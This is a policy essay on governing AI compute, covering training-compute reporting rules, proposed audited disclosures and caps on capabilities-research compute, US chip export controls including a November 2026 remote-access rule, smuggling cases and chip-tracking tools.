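For a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text, this gives 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Running 8,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation would do about 2.5 × 10^25, so the two figures agree. If the chip records had shown 16,000 H100s, an official could ask what the other 8,000 were used for. The check works less well for reinforcement learning, where much of the compute goes into generating attempts at a task and the total depends on how many attempts the developer runs.

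European developers must also keep records of a model's training compute, training time and energy use, and the Commission's AI Office can ask to see them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying misleading information.

California's SB 53 does not require developers to report how much compute they use. Their transparency reports give details such as a model's release date, intended uses and restrictions, and the largest developers also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state can learn which companies consider themselves above 10^26 FLOP, but not by how much, and it gets no reports from those just below. A report published at release also comes too late for the state to prepare for unexpected capabilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds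 for AI Governance*, a law journal article, warns that more capable models are likely to have dangerous capabilities that nobody has observed in existing ones, which is a good reason to want notice before training, as in Europe.

Neither system shows how quickly a developer is improving its methods, because most of its research compute can go to experiments that are each too small to report.

### Accounting for all of a company's compute

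*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives two reasons to examine a developer's whole compute budget. First, a rule that only delays training runs creates an overhang of unused methods. Second, a company can use unmonitored computers to break almost any rule. For example, if a company promises to wait 60 days before using a new model for its own research, an auditor cannot confirm this without knowing how the company is using all its chips, including any it has not disclosed.

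Larsen and Dean set out in November 2026 how such disclosures could work. A company would first log every job on its chips in one database. Each entry would give the hours used, the chip type, the dates and the person or account responsible. For research, the entry would also point to the code and data, the AI agent that started the job (if one did), and any further jobs or agents it launched, so an auditor could follow a chain of work that no human had started directly. For customer use, the log would record the model, the amount of text processed and whether any of the output was later used in training.

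The company would then convert the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-hours. The conversion ratio can change the result a great deal. Suppose a company uses 100,000 older chips for research and 50,000 newer ones to serve customers. Research takes 50% of the total if one new chip counts as two old ones, but 33% if it counts as four. Both ratios might be defensible, because newer chips are often better at serving customers than their rated speed implies. Larsen and Dean would have companies publish the ratios they use, but a regulator that wanted to compare companies would have to set the ratios itself.

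AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that do not, and the company would estimate how much of its hardware was idle because it was broken, held in reserve or newly installed. The company would publish the share of compute in each category, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its likely error, and any discrepancies that an independent auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects it had classified as not advancing capabilities. The auditor would check all of this.

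The table gives Larsen and Dean's example of a company's disclosure, and the same company's disclosure after it has moved compute out of capabilities research. The figures are illustrative.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
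| Research that does not advance capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The second row counts towards capabilities because a company that trains on its customers' conversations uses them to improve its models. The share that a rule would limit is therefore 66% before and 20% after.

### Capping the research share

Under the "before" allocation, a company with a million H100-equivalents uses 660,000 of them to advance capabilities. A 15% cap would limit it to 150,000, and it would have to use the other 510,000 for something else. Much of that would probably be serving customers, which brings in money, so the cap costs the company less than switching the chips off would. The cap can also be tightened or relaxed without moving hardware.

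However, a cap on research's share of compute would still let the amount of research compute grow with a company's total, and AI companies are growing fast. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, and that OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. Lowering the research share from 66% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.4. A company whose total compute quadruples every year would be back at its old amount of research compute after about 13 months, and one whose total triples every year would be back after about 16. To hold the amount constant, a regulator would have to lower the cap as the total grew, from 15% to under 4% after one year of fourfold growth.

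How much such a cut slows research depends on how far researchers can make up for missing chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour stayed the same, a 4.4-fold cut in compute would roughly halve the speed of progress. But AI agents do a growing share of the labour, and they run on the same chips. If they did all of it, the exponents on labour and compute would add up to 1, and progress would be 4.4 times slower. For a tenfold cut, the same reasoning gives a slowdown of 2.8 to 10 times, which includes the AI Futures Project's estimate of six.

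METR estimates that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to add research compute as its staff became more productive, and that AI's share falls below half once this compute is counted. If he is right, limits on research compute act on one of the main causes of the acceleration. The exponents in his model are a modelling choice, though he says his main result does not depend on them.

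Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, by a year. The length of the delay depends on how close the explosion is. If progress becomes *k* times slower when the explosion is *T* years away at normal speed, then

delay = (*k* − 1) × *T*

If *k* is between 1.95 and 4.4 and the cap delays the explosion by one year, then without a cap the explosion would come between three and a half months and about a year after January 2027. If it were further away, the same cap would delay it longer, although growth in the company's total compute would offset part of the extra delay. The estimate also assumes that the cap starts on time and that companies obey it. No law imposes a cap, so a January start would have to be voluntary.

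Larsen and Dean themselves think a year is probably not enough. They say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail."

### The figures Anthropic has published

Anthropic has already released part of such an account. On 17 September 2026 it estimated that safety work had used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic mentioned that such numbers could be used to reserve a share of compute for safety and to limit the share available to AI research agents.

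These are shares of research compute, not of all compute. The invented company in Larsen and Dean's example uses 68% of its compute for research, including 4% for research that does not advance capabilities. That 4% is about 6% of its research compute, which is close to the real company's share.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute spent on safety does not measure the company's whole safety effort. This is reasonable, since a researcher who studies how a model reasons may need a few dozen chips, while a large pretraining run needs tens of thousands. A rule reserving a quarter of all compute for safety, as the AI Futures Project has suggested, would require far more compute than safety researchers now use, and a company might fill the quota with any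 work it could label as safety.

One week is also a short sample, and the shares could have been quite different if a large training run had begun or ended that week. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have outside evaluators monitor the numbers, which it expects to change if developers agree to slow down.

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports from the company's prospectus for selling shares to the public that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. The figures are in dollars rather than chip-hours, and the filing has no category for safety. Still, it shows that a company can publish a rough allocation without giving away its methods.

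### What counts as capabilities research

A compute cap can only work as well as its definition of what it limits. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition under which cutting the counted compute slows progress, even when companies rename or rearrange their work to avoid the cap. They also want experts to mostly agree on how to apply it.

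Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all of these conditions. Westover and Sheffield reject this because they want companies to be free to use compute for safety, and because giving customers access spreads power more widely and lets outsiders learn what the models can do. They exclude customer use, narrowly defined safety work and narrowly defined product development, but would count the safety work and product development if officials found them too hard to judge.

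Many projects fit more than one category. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. A tool for finding errors in a model's reasoning can help monitor the model or train a stronger one. Larsen and Dean would count any work that advances capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield likewise think it is much worse to miss work that speeds up AI than to count some that does not. They also ignore activities that need little compute, so the auditor does not have to settle most small disputes.

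A broad definition of capabilities work could discourage safety research. Under a 15% cap, a safety project that counts as capabilities work competes for chips with the company's next model, and managers may well choose the model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier) lists not discouraging companies from reducing risks among the aims of an accounting standard. One remedy would be a small separate allowance for projects that mix safety and capabilities work, provided the company publishes the results or shares them with a regulator. In Anthropic's July figures, safety took only about 6% of research compute, so even a generous allowance would add little to the total under the cap.

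The random sample of projects gives outsiders some way to check the labels. If the company picks *n* projects in proportion to the compute they use, and a fraction *f* of the supposedly harmless compute is mislabelled, then

chance that the sample includes a mislabelled project = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

A sample of 30 projects has about a 26% chance of including a mislabelled one if 1% of the compute is mislabelled, 79% if 5% is, and 96% if 10% is. Even at 1%, fortnightly samples would almost certainly include one within a year. But a reader has to recognise a mislabelled project from the company's own description, so the auditor should also read the code behind some of the sampled projects.

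Companies will probably use AI for most of the sorting. Anthropic has done something similar to measure how much of its research Claude leads. It had Claude study a catalogue drawn from about 15,000 of the company's development tasks and had a separate Claude model grade them, IT之家 reports. Sorting on this scale is evidently practical. But a company's own model is an unreliable way to determine whether the company is within a legal limit, so an auditor could check its classifications by having another developer's model classify part of the same log.

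### Rented chips and trade secrets

The user of the chips should keep the log, because the owner may not know what the chips are being used for. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also assigns compute to the user. Its outside estimates cover the compute that a developer uses for research and inference, whether it owns the chips or rents them. The national total would be too high if the owner and the user both reported the same chips as their own, and too low if each left the reporting to the other.

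Outside estimates can expose only large omissions. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 runs from 28% below the central figure to 25% above it, so an outsider would notice if a company left out half of its chips but not if it left out a tenth. Rental contracts, invoices and the cloud companies' own records allow a much more precise check, if the auditor is allowed to see them.

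A developer can also use another company's computers for research without renting chips. It might pay for a rival's model and have it write code or design experiments, or a partner might do the research and pass on the results. The weaknesses that most worry Larsen and Dean are outside compute and misclassified research, partly because a company can end up doing either without telling an outright lie. They want each disclosure to state explicitly that the company is doing neither, which would give the executive who signs it a reason to check.

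The log would be extremely sensitive because it would hold a company's research code, the composition of its training data and the identities of its customers. The public needs only the percentages, and an auditor could read the rest on the company's premises without taking a copy. Some customers pay for the AI company to keep no record of their conversations. For those customers, the log would show how much text a model processed but not what it was about, so an auditor could not tell whether one of them was secretly doing the company's research. The auditor could still ask who these customers are and look more closely at any with ties to the developer.

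Publishing only percentages would hide growth in a company's total compute from the public. If research stayed at 15% of compute while the total quadrupled, the published figure would not change. Regulators, at least, should receive the total in H100-hours.

### Liability for false reports

Larsen and Dean would start by putting the disclosures in the safety framework that SB 53 already requires from large developers. The law forbids materially false statements about whether a company follows its framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic spent about $1 million on compute every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so bad publicity would probably worry such a company more than the fine.

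They want the disclosures to move as soon as possible to financial filings, or to a regulation with serious penalties. Investors can sue over a material misstatement in a prospectus, and directors can be personally liable, so companies check these documents carefully. But securities law protects people who lose money, so if a company overstates its safety research and its shares do not fall, investors may have no claim. A statute that requires the disclosures, with fines that rise with turnover, as in Europe, would protect the public more directly.

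The law should distinguish lying from honest error, because every disclosure will contain some error. For instance, it could penalize a company that hides a discrepancy from the auditor but not one that promptly corrects its own figures. Without that protection, a careful company would have reason to report vague ranges and avoid looking for mistakes.

### How accurate the reports could be

Larsen and Dean think the basic procedure of logging, classifying and auditing is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real cap would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company is trying to deceive auditors. They base this figure on an analysis of how a company might cheat and how much each countermeasure would help. Nobody has yet run such an audit on a frontier developer, so the figure still needs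 to be tested in a trial, and a cautious regulator would plan for a larger error.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified now or in the near future. But in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, finds that the technical tools for checking a treaty are not ready to deploy. Both can be right, since an auditor with a company's cooperation can read its logs and interview its staff, while an inspector facing a hostile state needs equipment that works without relying on that state's honesty.

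An error of 6% would matter much more for some purposes than for others. If it means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reports using 15% for capabilities research, the most the cap allows, might be using 21%, which is 40% over the cap. By the formula with the exponent of 0.45, its research would go about 16% faster than it would at the cap, so most of the slowdown would remain.

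The same error is far too large for a limit on single training runs. Six per cent of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 is about 105,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in four weeks. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold in a year, the same hidden chips could then take four weeks to train a model that would need 6 × 10^26 FLOP today.

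## Restricting who can buy or rent advanced chips

Reporting laws work on companies that a government can inspect and fine. The United States controls chip exports to limit AI developers it cannot inspect or fine, above all those in China. Since November 2026 it has also restricted the chips they rent in other countries. The export controls have been in place longer than any other compute measure, so there is some evidence of what they achieve.

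### How a chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence. An exporter starts by looking up the item on a control list, where AI chips have the code 3A090 and servers that contain them have 4A090. Each entry sets a performance line, and for chips the main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

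An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, which gives the same TPP. The strictest category begins at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. It also includes some slower chips with high performance for their area.

The exporter then checks the destination and the buyer. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. The rules also consider where the buyer is headquartered, so a sale to a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company needs the same licence as a sale to its parent. BIS reviews some licence applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it refuses unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to, and others case by case, which gives the applicant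 a real chance.

TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, but American law covers them. Under the "foreign direct product rule", the United States claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with certain American technology or equipment, which every leading chip factory uses. Few other governments could impose such a control alone.

### From the first chip rule to renewed sales

BIS issued its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence for China if it was fast both at calculation and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by legally selling China the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the originals but had connections slow enough to stay under the limit. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in effect from 17 November 2023, dropped the connection test, so the H800 needed a licence too. Nvidia then designed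 the H20 to fall under the new limits. It has about a seventh of the H100's TPP but faster memory, which the rule did not measure, so it is weak for training but good for inference.

Later rules also covered chip production, because BIS has said it aims to restrict China's ability to make advanced chips as well as to buy them. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Analysts had also found a TSMC-made part inside a Huawei AI processor, although TSMC was not allowed to supply Huawei. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore set out checks for chip factories and packaging firms, which must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless they have good evidence that it isn't.

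Five days before leaving office, the Biden administration published its last and most ambitious measure, the AI Diffusion Rule (BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). The rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Close allies would have been largely exempt, arms-embargoed countries would have got almost nothing, and most other countries would each have been allocated 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, through 2027. BIS planned to publish how much of its allocation each country had used. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year would have needed no licence, and approved data-centre operators would have had separate allowances. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that an operator from the United States or certain allied countries could have got a single authorisation to build almost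 anywhere. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced unpublished models.

Chip companies and several allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It also began to reopen sales to China, agreeing that summer to grant licences for the H20, which it had required since April. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if the sale meets certain conditions. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as an H100 and faster memory, qualifies. So does AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900.

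BIS justified these sales by the need to maintain American technological superiority, which is also the usual argument for blocking them.

### The rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent thousands of them in Malaysia. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips never entered China, so the rental needed no licence.

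BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes much of this gap. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total.

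Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that the total can cover one data centre or several "linked" ones that share work and data as a single system. The control also applies when a data centre changes its use. For example, an operator that bought its chips for European customers needs a licence before it provides more than this amount to Chinese customers, even if somebody else imported the chips. The licence requirement still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server.

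Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will review applications case by case, so some rentals may continue. The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users.

A separate licence requirement now covers all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter licensing of their own chip purchases.

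The rule also gives chip designers in countries that need a licence fewer ways to show a factory that their product is not an AI chip. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and an exception for chip manufacturing.

Three parts of the new control will be hard to enforce. The recommender exemption is understandable, since shopping and social media companies use many AI chips for ordinary business, but the same chips can train a language model at night. An operator would have to check what its customer runs, which the customer may not allow. The licence duty depends on "knowledge", so exporters and data centres must investigate who ultimately owns a customer, and a chain of resellers can hide the owner. Operators that keep serving Chinese customers without a licence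 risk "future export restrictions", but this threat is weaker for those that already have all the chips they want.

The rule also appears to exclude chips that stay in the United States, since it applies to exports and transfers abroad. This gap matters less for oversight, because American officials can question the operators of American data centres directly.

BIS may be reluctant to enforce the rule. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026), takes this as a sign that Commerce resisted the rule until the White House forced it to publish. Reluctance would matter because case-by-case licensing gives the reviewing agency a great deal of discretion.

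The details may still change. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the department used a 2018 export control law to act without prior public comment. The department is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the 12,000,000 threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues.

### What a company can do with 12,000,000 TPP

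Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 H100s, which would cost some $19 million at $25,000 each. Running at 40% utilisation for a year, they would do

760 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31,536,000 ≈ 10^25 FLOP

or about twice that in 8-bit arithmetic. By coincidence, a year's use of the largest rental that needs no licence comes to the European threshold for systemic risk.

The line does stop a company from renting enough chips in a single data centre to train a model at today's frontier. At 16-bit precision, 760 H100s would need about a century to match the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. But they are enough to train a good model. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model gives a total of 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. That cluster would be 2.7 times the new line, but a company with 760 similar chips could repeat the run in about five months.

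Better algorithms will make this allowance more valuable. The table shows how long 760 H100s would need to reach a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today, if the compute required falls by a factor *g* each year.

| Training starts | *g* = 6 | *g* = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 years | 10 years |
| In one year | 21 months | 8 months |
| In two years | 3.5 months | 15 days |

BIS would therefore have to lower the threshold repeatedly to keep any particular capability out of reach. Otherwise, the control will mainly limit how many copies of a model a Chinese company can run on rented chips and how many experiments it can do at once.

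A company could also rent 750 chips at each of ten unconnected data centres. If it connected the sites for one training run, they would probably count as linked. But it could run separate experiments, or copies of a finished model, without connecting them, so a patient company could do much of its research this way. BIS would have to compare customer records from all ten operators to notice, and the rule requires regular reports only on exempt American companies in the five named countries.

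### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The estimate relies on reported smuggling cases and other indirect evidence. The low end would supply a few university laboratories and one modest cluster. If one buyer collected the median number of chips in one place, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about three weeks.

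Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. The two estimates share an author, so they are not independent. The later one also combines smuggling, which is illegal, with rentals, which BIS had long treated as outside its rules, and the two need different remedies. Customs officers and police can pursue smugglers, and location checks on the chips could help them. To address rentals, BIS needs the data centres' customer records.

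Megaspeed International, a company based in Singapore, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers and rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, according to Grunewald. American officials suspect that it also diverted advanced chips to China, which would have broken the law (Tang, *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, 2026). The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026).

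Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that Megaspeed imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. If a chip and its share of the server cost $50,000, that is about 16,000 chips, some twenty times the number of H100s allowed under the new rental threshold. The most useful lesson for anyone designing controls is that a manufacturer's distributors, and their customers, can keep supplying a company after the manufacturer stops selling to it.

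Other cases suggest that Megaspeed was not unusual. Prosecutors have charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held the usual eight chips, the total was about 7,300. That many H100s could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in 40 days. Yang (2026) found in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that Chinese universities on an American blacklist have also obtained Nvidia chips. These cases show that chips get past the restrictions, but they are little help in estimating the total, because investigators find only some of the smugglers.

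The new rule has already disrupted legal trade. Within a week, Nvidia had halted shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) reports that Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply. A halt does more to stop diversion than a licence requirement, but it cuts off buyers who have nothing to do with China, and they may look for suppliers outside American control.

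### Have the controls held China back?

China has much less compute than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025. That is about a million H100-equivalents, not counting smuggled chips or chips rented abroad. If those added almost as much again, as Grunewald's estimate implies, all of China's AI developers and internet companies together had nearly two million, only a little more than the roughly 1.7 million that OpenAI alone was using at the time.

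The controls probably explain part of this difference, though Chinese technology companies also spend far less on data centres than American ones and would have had a smaller share anyway. But companies would not pay smugglers' prices or rent servers in Malaysia for chips they could easily buy at home, so the controls must have made the chips more expensive or harder to get.

The gap between the two countries' models is narrower than the gap in their compute. Epoch AI compared the dates when American and Chinese models reached the same score on its capability index and found that Chinese models have lagged by an average of about seven months since 2023. The AI Futures Project estimates a lag of four to eight months. China has perhaps a tenth of the world's compute and would be further behind if compute were all that mattered. Chinese developers have made good use of few chips, and chip controls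 do not stop them from copying American methods or training on the outputs of American models.

Nobody can observe how large the lag would be without controls. It might have been three months, in which case the controls have worked well, or it might have been the same seven months. The lag also doesn't measure how much a Chinese company can use its models. With fewer chips, it can serve fewer customers and run fewer AI agents, even if its best model is nearly as good.

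Chinese chip production is harder to assess because estimates of Huawei's output differ so much. A senior Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), the chip research firm SemiAnalysis used component supplies to estimate about 800,000, including chips Huawei could assemble from a stock of TSMC-made parts. The firm thought a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would limit further growth.

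A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers it would otherwise have to compete for, but if SemiAnalysis is right about memory, controls on memory and manufacturing equipment limit how many of those customers Huawei can supply. Letting Nvidia sell finished chips while blocking memory would weaken Huawei's business but give Chinese AI developers more compute. Blocking both would reduce Chinese compute the most now, but would also give China the strongest reason to replace every foreign supplier.

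### What the chip makers and the Chinese government say

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology, The National reports. Before the November rule, he lobbied President Trump to allow some direct sales, from which Nvidia earns money.

Selling Nvidia chips to China does slow the growth of Huawei's market, because developers who write their software for Nvidia chips find it expensive to switch. But China's dependence on these chips is useful to Washington only if Washington might later cut off the supply, and Beijing knows this. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 even when the United States allowed its sale. Meanwhile, each H200 sold gives China as much rated compute as an H100 would. Selling the chips is therefore a poor choice for anyone who expects the next two or three years to be decisive,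 though it makes more sense if the competition will last for decades.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), which represents American chip makers, submitted detailed comments on the first rule. Later that year it asked the government not to impose further restrictions until it had studied their effects and coordinated them with allies. Coordination is also reasonable on safety grounds, because a control that doesn't apply to foreign suppliers mainly moves sales to them.

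China's government rejects the controls. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and an overreach of American jurisdiction, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry believes the rule departs from an understanding between the two countries' leaders and has threatened countermeasures if the United States persists. Both outlets belong to the Chinese state or the ruling party, so their reports are good evidence of the official position but not of what China would do without the controls.

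### Does a larger lead make AI safer?

Most official arguments for the controls are about winning the AI race. John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman, welcomed the November rule because it "will help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). BIS also argues that China could use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop weapons of mass destruction. Neither argument addresses the danger that an American company loses control of its own model, and the controls do not require any developer to test a model or train it more carefully.

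A control could still reduce that danger by keeping the number of frontier developers small. Officials would have fewer companies to supervise, and an agreement to slow down would need fewer signatures. The benefit is limited because the controls leave all five large American developers in place. China would also have to join any serious agreement, even if it were far behind.

The stronger safety argument is that a lead gives the United States room to slow down. Suppose that the lead is worth *L* months of normal American progress, that China moves at a fraction *r* of the normal American speed, and that American companies slow to a fraction *s*. Then

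time until China catches up = *L* / (*r* − *s*)

The AI Futures Project's central estimate is that a tenfold cut in research compute would slow AI progress to a sixth of its normal speed. If the United States slowed down that much with a six-month lead, China would catch up in nine and a half months if it moved at 0.8 of the normal American speed. If chip controls reduced China's speed to 0.5, catching up would take 18 months, nearly doubling the time available for careful work. Both figures for China's speed are guesses, but slowing China would clearly lengthen that time.

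By the same formula, controls add nothing to safety if American companies keep going at full speed, because *s* is then 1 and slowing China only increases the lead. No American law now uses the lead to slow AI development. Until one does, controls offer at most the option of a longer slowdown later, and a government that values its lead for its own sake may never take that option.

However, critics say that controls encourage a race, because a Chinese leader who sees the United States trying to keep China weak has more reason to fund AI heavily and less reason to accept delays for safety. This is plausible, but China already had the ambition in 2017, five years before the first chip rule, when it published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. American companies have also raced one another without any export controls between them. So the controls may intensify the race with China, but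 lifting them would be unlikely to end it.

A more concrete drawback is that the ban on finished chips speeds up China's shift to making its own, although the controls on equipment and memory slow it down. As China makes more of its own chips, its total will become harder to count under a later agreement, and other governments will have less power to cut off its supply.

Lost trust is hard to measure, but the events of November offer a small test. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that chip controls remained in dispute there. The two leaders still agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). In September,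 they had agreed to set up a channel for talks on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

The new rule therefore did not stop the two governments from talking. But neither agreement limits compute or lets one side inspect the other, so both required little trust. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the chip curbs as a test of the improved relationship. Agreement will be harder when one government asks the other to open its data centres to inspectors, and China may then suspect that the inspectors are looking for the next thing to restrict.

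BIS could make the controls more useful for safety without loosening them. Because it now reviews data-centre licences case by case, it could approve some on condition that the operator keeps usage logs, reports any training run above an agreed size and lets an independent body check them. A Chinese developer that accepted these terms would get chips, and outsiders would learn something about its training. The developer would be much more likely to accept if the checker were not an American agency and passed on only the facts the licence required.

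## Tracking chips and finding undeclared data centres

Usage logs cover only the chips that a company admits to having. Inspectors need other tools to find undeclared chips, and many of the tools that a treaty would need are still only designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 of them as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering work but no new science), in need of research and development, or speculative. The ratings are based on published work rather than tests, and take the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The table gives the ratings for the tools covered here.

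| Tool | Readiness | What an inspector learns |
|---|---|---|
| Trade records | Now | Which countries import unusual numbers of chips |
| Chip register | Near-term | Who should have each chip, and where |
| Cloud billing records | Now | How much compute a customer rented |
| Customer identity checks | Near-term | Who the customer is |
| Location check by signal delay | Near-term, in software | The greatest distance a chip can be from a known server |
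| Offline licensing | Research needed | Nothing directly: it disables unlicensed chips |
| On-chip metering | Research needed | How much calculation a chip has done |
| Proof of training | Research needed | Whether a declared training run is what the chips really did |

### Sales records and a chip register

Chip makers keep sales records and customs offices record imports, so some tracking is possible today. If a country's chip imports jump and nobody is building data centres there, dealers are probably passing the chips on. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has used public sources to identify the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold. Chinese owners account for about 1.1 million of the rest, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million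 unaccounted for. A million H100s could complete about thirty 10^26 FLOP training runs simultaneously in 90 days.

A register would replace these estimates with a list of chips. Each chip would have a unique identifier, and its owner would report every move from the factory to the data centre and then to the scrapyard. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips finer than 14 nanometres in 2023, so officials could register new chips where they are made.

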